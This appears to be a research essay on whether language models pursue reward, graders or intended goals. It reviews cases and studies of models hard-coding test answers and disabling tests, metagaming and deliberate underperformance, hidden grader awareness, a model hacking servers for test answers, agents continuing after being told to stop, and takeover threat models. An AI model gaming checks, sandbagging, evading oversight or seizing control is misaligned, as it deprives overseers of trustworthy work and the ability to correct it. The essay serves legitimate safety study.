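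The essay's explanation is that the model behaves differently when a task looks like a *graded episode*, such as a training task or a benchmark. The author compares this to a person who played for marks at school but doesn't try to guess a secret marking scheme at work. In an informal experiment that supports this idea, the author put Claude models in a loop that returned a numerical score for each attempt, and the models fixated on the score and exploited its flaws. When the author removed the score and presented the same marking criteria as a description of what was wanted, the results were much better, though perhaps slightly worse by the original criteria.

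The author calls this evidence anecdotal, and METR's tasks differ from a conversation about design in other ways. One reader thought the length of unsupervised work mattered more than whether a task looks graded. This reader would leave a model working until several hundred tests passed, then find that it had disabled 15 and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. Another reader thought models cheat as a last resort, when a task is too hard for them. METR's results fit that too, since the tasks on which every attempt involved cheating were long. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Measuring how much each of these factors matters would require varying them one at a time.

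A researcher who had worked on the o3 measurements objected that the essay gave too much weight to one person's experience. Others, including Greenblatt, see models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary programming, and nobody had claimed that they cheat all the time. The researcher also disputed the essay's claim that Sol's skill at software design is a sign that training passes on abilities more readily than bad habits. Developers probably train that skill directly, by having other models score designs against written criteria.

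If so, the puzzle may have a less comforting answer. Another reader suggested that a complicated grader is hard to second-guess, so the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what the user wants. Sol might then have the same goal when it cheats on a benchmark as when it helps with a design, which is to get a favourable judgment from a grader. Its behaviour would differ because it had learned to expect better graders in some settings than in others.

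The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. The essay's author accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cites the experiments on o3 as evidence. The author also finds it plausible that models often cheat in everyday coding, because the essay's main claim is only that their behaviour depends on context. The researcher considers it reasonable to say that the balance between reflex and pursuit probably varies with context. They still disagree about how common pursuit is in ordinary use.

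Good behaviour in ordinary use also doesn't show how much risk a model poses. The essay was a response to several incidents in tests of hacking ability, including one in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

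### Reasoning about oversight that the task does not mention

If a model's behaviour depends on whether a task looks graded, its written reasoning might show when it takes a task to be graded. OpenAI's study of metagaming, which used Apollo Research's tests, looked for such reasoning in o3. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in deployment, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, o3 might recognise that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

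OpenAI stresses that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one case, o3 was instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone might inspect the record, and obeyed. The developers got the result they wanted, but this reason to obey would disappear if the model thought nobody was looking. In another test, o3 filled in a survey about the powers it would like, then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had begun.

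Some of this reasoning responds to incentives, unlike a verbal tic. In a quiz, OpenAI told o3 that a score above some threshold would prevent its deployment. Over the course of training, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated. When OpenAI instead said that a score *below* the threshold would prevent deployment, this reasoning did not increase. The questions were the same, but only the first version gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. This is evidence of flexible reasoning, though it doesn't show whether the model wanted to be deployed or was working out which answer would earn a good grade.

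Metagaming is much rarer in real use, at least in what models write. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of internal work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. By contrast, late in its capabilities training, o3 recognised alignment tests in about a fifth of its answers to them. This difference is consistent with the idea that context matters, but we can't tell how much of it is due to context, because the samples came from different models and o3 had not yet had safety training.

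Written reasoning also doesn't show everything a model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests designed to tempt them, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent. A fall in such writing is therefore hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. METR took Sol's open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect worse problems, but also warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, in case that model had learned to hide it.

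The essay's more basic objection to the concept is that whether a grader lies "outside" a task depends on what the person who wrote the task had in mind. One developer might ask an agent to repair the billing program and find it strange for the agent to think about how anyone will check the repair. Another might send the same request and expect the agent to think about that. The agent sees only the words, and it can't work out which developer wrote them without reasoning about matters outside the task.

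The researcher agreed that the definition is loose and needs improvement, but thought many cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because something might be monitoring it. That seems right, so the trend in o3 is more informative than any single rate. A stricter or looser reading of "outside" would change all the percentages, but would be less likely to turn a large increase into a decrease.

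### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has looked for signs that models think about graders without writing it down. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's internal activity at one token into a short text description. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the first large search of a model's activity for awareness of a grader. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning, translated its activity at 50 random tokens in each into text, and had another model judge whether each description concerned a grader. In around 5 percent of episodes, Anthropic found awareness of a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned and the model never wrote about. In 0.5 percent, it classed the awareness as "exploitative", meaning that the model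 seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. The 0.5 percent includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, where some such thoughts would be unsurprising.

The 5 percent could be too low. If the model thinks about its grader at 1 percent of the tokens in an episode, a sample of 50 tokens has only a 39 percent chance of including any of those tokens. It could also be too high. If the method wrongly reports a grader at one token in a thousand, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 percent, of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. Anthropic had some evidence from other experiments that at least some of the signs were real, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The figure is also an average over training, so the rate in the released model may be different.

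Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards, divides some of its coding tasks into those with a high and a low risk that the model would exploit a model-based grader. Both ordinary and exploitative awareness were much more common in the high-risk tasks, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Random errors by the tool would not produce that pattern. A second method gave consistent results. Anthropic compared the network's activity after a phrase about writing code with its activity after a phrase about writing code that would be graded. The difference between the two was more strongly present in the episodes that the first method had flagged.

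Awareness of graders grew during training, mainly in the high-risk tasks, and was lower in deployment than in those tasks. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. While the model worked on a sample of the high-risk tasks, the researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with being graded. As a control, they did the same with a pattern taken from two sentences about a train. Weakening the grader pattern made the model less likely to label minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, and announce that it was following instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that weakening the pattern also lowered the reward the model earned in training.

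The effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. It did not run the opposite experiment of strengthening the pattern and checking whether the model cheated more. It also used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one it released.

These results don't clearly show either reflex or pursuit. A reflex with no connection to grading wouldn't weaken along with the grader pattern. But the model may have learned that being graded is a cue for certain phrases, much as a student might underline key words in every exam without considering who will mark it. Showing pursuit would require evidence that the model advertises its conduct *less* when it believes that a grader dislikes this. The essay makes a similar point, that weakening the pattern might just make the model care less about what the judge wants. Because users still see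 these phrases in conversations that nobody is grading, the cue can't be their only cause.

### Placing a model on a kind of task

The evidence from o3, Sol and the Claude models is easier to explain if a model's position on the range depends on the kind of task. The same weights can produce an agent that serves its user in one setting and its grader in another. This also explains how careful people can disagree about a model they all use. Suppose the billing agent writes special cases for its tests in 1 percent of the repairs it makes in conversation with a developer, and in 60 percent of those it makes alone in a loop with a visible score. A company that uses the loop for 5 percent of its repairs will find special cases in about 4 percent of them, while a company that uses it for half will find them in about 30 percent.

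Even on one kind of task, a model's goal may have several referents. If the agent sides with the grader in half of its attempts, it might want to please the grader in some attempts and to serve customers in others. Or it might weigh both aims every time, with the two closely balanced. Developers could help distinguish these cases by offering a growing bonus for reports that hide a flaw. An agent that switches between the two motives would keep hiding the flaw in about half of its attempts, while an agent that weighs them would hide it more often as the bonus grows.

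A spread can also describe an observer's uncertainty about a model that has just one goal, which is easy to confuse with a real mixture of goals. More observations of the right kind would narrow the uncertainty but not the mixture.

Some behaviour will have no goal beyond the action itself. If the agent writes "All payment paths verified" out of pure reflex, it is not trying to achieve any further result. Developers can still ask what training rewarded and how to stop the behaviour.

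### A test to separate reflex from pursuit

Contrastive finetuning, which gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, could help show which faults are reflexes. Suppose developers train one copy of the billing agent on documents that say graders reward a blanket claim that everything was verified, while users prefer a list of what the agent did not check. They train the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then make the same repairs, some in conversation with a developer and some in an automated loop with a running score. The table uses invented percentages to show how often the agent might write the blanket claim under four explanations.

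| Explanation | Conversation, grader likes the claim | Conversation, users like the claim | Scored loop, grader likes the claim | Scored loop, users like the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reflex | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A reflex set off by signs of grading | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Pursuit of the grader's judgment everywhere | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Serving users in conversation and the grader in the loop | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

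The repairs must be equally long, difficult and lightly supervised in both settings, or the loop might differ for the reasons that readers of the essay proposed. As in the experiments on o3, each copy must also remember both preferences, because an agent that has forgotten what its grader likes would appear to have a reflex. One safeguard is to include a harmless choice, such as the style of quotation marks, in the same documents. If the agent adapts its quotation marks to the grader but still makes the blanket claim, the claim is probably a reflex.

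Intermediate results would be harder to interpret. An agent that acts from reflex in half of its attempts and pursues the grader's judgment in the other half would make the claim 85 percent of the time in one copy and 45 percent in the other. An agent that always pursues the grader's judgment but often forgets what the grader wants could produce a similar gap. Looking separately at the attempts where the agent recalled the grader's preferences would help tell the two apart, if there were enough of them.

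Developers could also test an agent that cheats by blocking its usual route. If it can no longer read the hidden tests, an agent that cheats by reflex will keep trying to open the same file, while one pursuing a passing grade will look for other ways to get it. However, an agent that wants correct bills will also try something new when its first repair fails. Blocking a route can therefore show that an agent is flexible, but to find out what its goal is, developers still need to change its beliefs about what each party wants.

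## Whether intermediate goals act like reward-seeking or like goals about the world

Suppose the developers have run such experiments and concluded that the billing agent wants its tests to pass. They still need to predict how it will behave. An agent that wants reward might one day overwrite the register, whereas an agent that wants correct bills would gain nothing by doing so. It isn't obvious which of these the test-passing agent will resemble, and the same is true of agents that want a high reward-model score, a reviewer's approval, or the task done as written.

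The predictions below assume that each agent has exactly one goal, plans competently and understands its situation. Real models probably don't have just one goal, since habits and mixed motives explain much of what they do. The predictions are most useful for whatever part of a model's behaviour adapts to circumstances.

### Six goals in five situations

The table covers five situations: the developers start to grade something new; nobody grades the work; the agent can alter the tests, the reward model and the register; the developers truthfully offer a large reward for sabotaging the billing program; and the agent has a chance to gain lasting control of the company's computers. "E" marks behaviour researchers have observed in a language model, and "A" marks a prediction that rests on argument alone. An "E" doesn't establish that the model had the goal in that row.

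| Goal | Grader changes | Nobody grades | Reward process can be altered | Honest offer of reward for sabotage | Lasting power within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bills (the intended outcome) | Same work (E) | Same work (A) | Leaves it alone (A) | Refuses (A) | Takes it only if it would help customers (A) |
| Task as written | Same work if the ticket is unchanged (E) | Keeps working toward the stated target (E) | Leaves it alone (A) | Refuses, unless the offer reads as an instruction (A) | Takes it only if the task requires it (A) |
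| Tests passing | Adapts to new tests and ignores other changes (E for adapting) | Depends on whether there are tests to run (A) | Edits the tests (E) | Accepts only if the tests will pass (A) | Has little use for it once the tests pass (A) |
| Reviewer's approval | Adapts to the new reviewer (E) | Works for users or an imagined reviewer, or slackens (A) | Influences the reviewer (A) | Depends on what the reviewer would think (A) | Wants it if someone could reverse the verdict (A) |
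| Reward-model score | Exploits new biases it learns about (E) | Writes for an imagined reward model, or slackens (A) | Alters the reward model (A) | Accepts if the score will be high (A) | Wants it if it raises this score (A) |
| Reward used in the update | Adapts to whatever earns reward (E) | Acts as if in training, or falls back on other motives (A) | Overwrites the register (E for rare edits to reward code) | Accepts if it believes the offer (E at low stakes only) | Takes it if the reward arrives within the episode (A) |

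The first column has the most evidence. That evidence includes the model that researchers trained to please users, which sided with users on short exercises, and the attempts in which o3 ignored a hint about reward and followed its instructions. Every cell in the last column is based on argument.

### How the middle goals respond to a new grader

*Why do models task game* describes experiments on goals in the middle of the range. In one, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model could check both requirements with a script, but the automatic check that normally protects the code was out of service. The model had instructions to submit its work only if it succeeded. In one attempt, it met the time limit by changing the charts, reasoned that nothing would catch this, and submitted.

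The researchers returned to a point just before that decision and ran the rest of the attempt many times. When they inserted a notice that the check was working again, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the check was still out of service had little or no effect, so a reminder about checks can't by itself explain the change. This kind of cheating occurred in only 2 of the 77 original attempts, but when it occurred, the model's belief about the check was a cause.

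In another experiment, the model had to add a script that would block any code with type errors, a kind of programming mistake. The existing code contained 258 of them, and in 69 of 100 attempts the model found a workaround instead of fixing them. It used workarounds less often when told that the script would be reviewed, but the drop was smaller when the reviewer was a simple pattern-matching program than when it was a senior engineer. When the reviewer was the program, the model often guessed which text the program would search for, then wrote a script that contained that text but ran the full check only in some circumstances.

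An agent that wanted clean code would have fixed the errors no matter who reviewed the script. Agents that wanted approval, a passing check or reward could all have behaved as DeepSeek did. So when the grader changes, these intermediate goals lead to much the same behaviour as reward-seeking, and the quality of the work depends on how good the grader is.

A third result fits reward-seeking less well. DeepSeek had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and one of its six tests wrongly said that 7 is not prime. The model hard-coded the wrong answer more often when a single failure meant a reward of 0 than when honest work still earned five sixths of the reward, but as long as there was some partial credit, its size made no difference. A pure reward-seeker would gain by hard-coding in every version, and gain more when the partial credit was smaller. DeepSeek behaved more like an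 agent trying to avoid outright failure.

Rewarding something the tests don't measure, such as short programs, distinguishes reward-seeking from test-passing, because an agent that only wants its tests to pass would ignore the bonus. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example of the opposite behaviour. A version of o3 found a grading file that checked for a certain way of handling text, and added code to handle text that way, although it had nothing to do with the task.

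### When nobody is grading

An agent that wants reward has nothing to pursue when there is no grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* argues that such an agent's behaviour is then no longer tied to its developers' intentions, because the approval it was tracking is undefined. In practice, the agent can rarely be sure that nobody is grading, because developers may train on samples of real use, so any task in deployment could earn a reward.

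In the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen distinguishes two ways an agent might handle this uncertainty. A *conditioning* agent always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against it, and imagines the most likely scenario in which it would be. A *non-conditioning* agent gives its desire for reward less weight when it thinks it is less likely to be in training.

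Suppose the billing agent can earn a reward of 1.45 by writing special cases or 1.40 by making a real repair, and it also cares slightly about customers, which adds the equivalent of 0.01 to the repair. It thinks there is a 2 percent chance that this task is part of training. If it conditions on being in training, it compares the extra 0.05 of reward with 0.01 and writes the special cases. If it instead weighs the extra reward by the chance of being in training, that reward is worth only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so it makes the repair. But if its minor motive were a wish for power, weighing by that chance would give that motive more influence too.

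Training might favour conditioning, because an agent that mistakes a training task for deployment may put in less effort and lose reward. But this pressure applies only to mistakes the agent makes during training. If no training task looks as much like deployment as actual deployment does, the agent may never learn to keep up its effort when deployed.

The intermediate goals depend less on anyone computing a reward. Even when no one does, someone still writes the task, tests often come with the code, and users still judge the result. But a reward model usually isn't running, so an agent that wants a score from an actual reward model faces the same problem as a reward-seeker. An agent that wants to write what a reward model *would* score highly can still pursue that goal.

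In the chart experiment, the researchers also told models that their branch would be deleted that night regardless of its state, and that no further work was needed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro frequently kept trying to get below 150 milliseconds. Gemini sometimes continued even after being told to end the session. In one attempt, DeepSeek wrote that it was very close and would try one more thing.

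If the models believed the notice, their work couldn't help users or earn a passing result. Their persistence therefore suggests that training left them with an attachment to the original task's target, or simply a habit of finishing. *Why do models task game* suggests that the models care about solving the problem for its own sake.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes disputed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol behaves well in everyday use. Neither these reports nor the replies to the paper settle what a model does when it is certain that nobody is grading, because neither side knew whether the model believed it was being graded.

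### Honest tests and why a model might not believe them

A model that pursues reward may behave well only because it expects its developers to catch misbehaviour and reward it less. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* calls this a simple "training game" dynamic. An honest test removes that reason to behave well by truthfully offering the model high reward for misbehaviour.

Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, credits the idea of an honest test to Holden Karnofsky and contrasts it with a trap. A trap deceives the model, for instance by making it seem that now is a good time to escape, and a capable model may notice the deception. An honest test tries to create a situation where the model's best option is to reveal its goal. In Redwood Research's version, the developers give the model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see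 whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

The test works best on a model that wants reward only in the current episode, because the prospect of retraining doesn't deter it. It is less reliable for schemers, because the developers don't know what to offer them, and schemers may expect to get far more by waiting.

The model also has to believe the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did, especially if they have deceived it before. Suppose the billing agent can earn 1.4 by doing its job, or 50 by sabotaging the program if the offer is genuine. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept if it thinks the offer has more than a 2.8 percent chance of being genuine. If it expects a penalty of 10 for falling into a trap, that chance must exceed 19 percent. Raising the offer lowers the threshold but may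 make it harder to believe the offer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes an attempt in which a model identified a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. In another, the model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. A model can therefore refuse because it is pursuing reward and has guessed that refusing will earn it.

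Developers could build a reputation for keeping their promises, or train models to trust descriptions of the reward. Redwood Research warns that developers who then exploit this trust may lose it, because future AIs will probably learn from experience during deployment that the descriptions were false.

Nobody has reported a high-stakes honest test of a leading model. The experiment in *Making deals with AIs* came somewhat close by offering models a bounty for reporting their own misalignment. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that prompts could lead it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported, among other faults, that wanting the bounty might itself be a subtle form of scheming. The organisers paid for these reports but considered the faults minor. The models lost nothing by admitting to well-known weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence about their goals.

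*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* gives more direct evidence on whether a model would do harm for reward. After finetuning on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, models also hacked when this required serious harm and evading oversight. This is evidence that a readiness to exploit a reward can extend to seriously harmful cases, though the researchers had taught the models the milder hacking by example.

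To detect an intermediate goal, developers must also offer the thing the agent wants. An agent that wants its tests to pass would refuse 50 units of reward for sabotage if the sabotage made the tests fail, but it might accept if the developers instead offered to make every test pass. An agent that wants approval might refuse because it assumes the person making the offer would disapprove if it accepted. An agent that follows the task as written might accept out of obedience if the offer sounded like a request. So whether an agent accepts or refuses doesn't show whether it wants reward or correct bills.

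### Are goals further downstream more dangerous?

Mallen also argues that goals further downstream of the reward tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice. Influence-seekers and schemers both have reason to hide from developers, and a schemer's plans may span decades. An agent that hard-codes answers to faulty tests has a goal far upstream of the reward. It has little ambition, and its behaviour may be coherent only in familiar settings.

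An agent with a more ambitious goal should accept much lower odds when deciding whether to seize control. Suppose an agent can either do its job or try to take over the company's computers, and gets nothing if the attempt fails. An agent that wants its tests to pass succeeds 98 percent of the time by working normally, so it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 98 percent. If an agent wants reward, and gets 1.4 from ordinary work but could use control to set the register to 100, a 1.4 percent chance is enough. A paperclip-maximiser that expects ordinary work to produce a thousandth as many paperclips as control would needs only a 0.1 percent chance.

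The agent that wants tests to pass and the agent that wants reward behave alike on most tasks, and their goals are one step apart on the causal graph. Their thresholds still differ by a factor of 70, because a pass can't be improved on, while the number in the reward register can keep rising. If the reward-seeking agent placed no extra value on reward above 2, its threshold would be 70 percent. A model's attitude to very large rewards may therefore matter more than whether its goal is one step closer to the reward.

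A modest goal does not guarantee safety. Carlsmith points out that even the goal of solving one mathematics problem correctly could lead a powerful optimiser to keep rechecking its answer with enormous computing resources. Redwood Research expects that sufficiently capable agents could eventually find it more reliable to take what they want than to depend on people. However, it is sceptical that reward on one episode would directly motivate taking over the world, and has reservations about whether AIs that capable will still have such goals.

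Agents with modest goals can also do harm long before they could seize power. An agent that only tries to do well on whatever people can check may produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. Such an agent is also easy to bribe because it takes little to satisfy it. Developers could offer to mark its tests as passed in return for good conduct, but a hostile person or another AI that expected to control the grading later could bribe it the same way.

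The claim about downstream goals describes only a tendency among idealised cases. For example, good service for next year's customers is also a downstream goal, but a model that protected its influence for those customers' sake might treat people much better than a reward-seeker would.

### Whether goals about reward survive reflection

An agent might stop caring about reward once it thinks about its own motives, partly because long-term goals have an advantage in shaping its future motives. Redwood Research adds that "reward" is a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent that has complete control of the reward process, or knows that nobody will ever train it again, can't easily work out what seeking reward would mean.

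The agent might then fall back on its other motives, keep acting as if it were in training, or settle on something new. Redwood Research worries that this could go wrong even if only one running copy adopts a long-term goal, because that copy could spread the goal through shared notes and code. The essay's precedent for traits spreading is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. But that example involves a persona and doesn't show an agent reasoning its way to a new goal.

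This argument is uncertain for several reasons. Short-term goals may also give an agent a reason to shape its future motives, since a change of motives can have short-term effects. An agent might reflect and conclude that it should do what its developers intended. If the developers continue to train it during deployment, "reward" keeps a clear meaning and the agent has less reason to reconsider. No experiment has yet followed an ordinary reward-seeking model through such a change.

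The intermediate goals probably differ in how well they would survive new tasks and reflection. "Do the task as written" applies wherever someone writes a task. "Make the tests pass" gives no direction on a task without tests, so an agent with this goal would need another one there. The goal of getting approval might change the most, because an agent that asked why approval mattered might start to care about what a well-informed person would think, or about making sure that nobody could ever disapprove.

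### When a small error about ends causes a large failure

An agent whose goal is close to the intended outcome can still do much worse than an agent with the right goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example.

An agent moves between three states. In the waiting state, it earns 0 per step. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a halfway state, where it earns −1 per step. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward *M* and sends the agent back to waiting. The designers want the agent to earn the highest average reward per step.

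Suppose *M* is 20 and ε is 0.01. The best policy is always to move on, which gives an average of

0.01 × (20 − 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.19.

Now suppose the designers mistakenly reward the halfway state as if it were slightly good in itself, with +1 instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, the full circuit earns 0.01 × (20 + 1) / 1.02, or about 0.21 per step, but staying halfway earns 1, so an agent that maximises it stays there forever. Its true reward then averages −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

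Marklund and colleagues describe such mistakes as a mixture of a state's reward and its *value*, which measures how good the future looks from that state:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

The halfway state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. The paper proves that any fixed amount of mixing, however slight, causes the same failure if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

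The mistake can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices, because people often choose something for what it leads to. The paper cites an earlier study in which an agent with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short periods of resisting a compulsion, because the AI earns reward for each one and would earn no more after a cure.

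These cases are dangerous because the agent can reach the real goal only rarely, but can return as often as it likes to a state that is useful as a step and bad to remain in. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example and expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings.

The result also concerns a faulty *reward function*, which training teaches the agent to satisfy. An agent with a faulty *learned goal* still has to earn reward from the grader during training. If the billing agent stopped halfway through its training tasks, it would earn little reward, and training would tend to correct it. For a learned goal to cause this kind of failure, the grader must also reward the halfway state, or the chance to stay there must arise only after training. The agent must also pursue its goal thoroughly enough to find that state and stay in it.

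Most versions of the billing agent's goals don't meet these conditions, because a test that has passed can't pass again. But an agent that maintains the program for a year and wants to see failing tests *start* to pass could break and repair the same function every day, while an agent that wants the tests to *be* passing would leave the function alone. The two would look identical in training, because each task there begins with one broken program and ends with its repair.

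A small change in what a goal is about can therefore cause a large change in harm, most obviously when the agent can collect the new object repeatedly or without limit. A larger change, such as from passing tests to getting a high number in the register, may make no difference for years if the agent can't reach the new object.

### An answer for each middle goal

*The task as written* acts mostly like a goal about the world. The goal doesn't depend on who grades the agent. An agent with this goal usually fails because of bad instructions, such as a ticket that tells it to delete legitimate charges, and developers can correct these failures by rewriting the ticket. The main doubt is whether training leaves a model with purely this goal, since models that kept working on a cancelled task were ignoring the most recent instruction.

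The goal of *passing the tests* acts like reward-seeking when the tests are faulty or the agent can edit them. Otherwise, it acts more like a limited goal about the world. An agent with this goal has no use for the register and little use for power. This holds only if "the tests" means a particular set of checks. A model that has learned to satisfy any check it finds, as DeepSeek sometimes appeared to do, is much closer to a reward-seeker.

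An agent that pursues the reward model's score behaves like a reward-seeker in nearly every situation. The two behave differently if a fault in the training system adds reward without raising the score. An agent also has less reason to take large risks for a score that can't exceed 1 than for a register that can hold any number.

An agent that wants *evaluator approval* may act like a reward-seeker or like an agent with a goal about the world, depending on the kind of approval it wants. An agent that wants the current reviewer to approve its work acts like a reward-seeker, while one that wants to deserve a well-informed reviewer's approval acts much more like an agent that wants correct bills. An agent that wants never to be judged inadequate may be harder to detect than either, because it would refuse an honest test, hide its mistakes, and still have a reason to control its evaluators after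 finishing every task.
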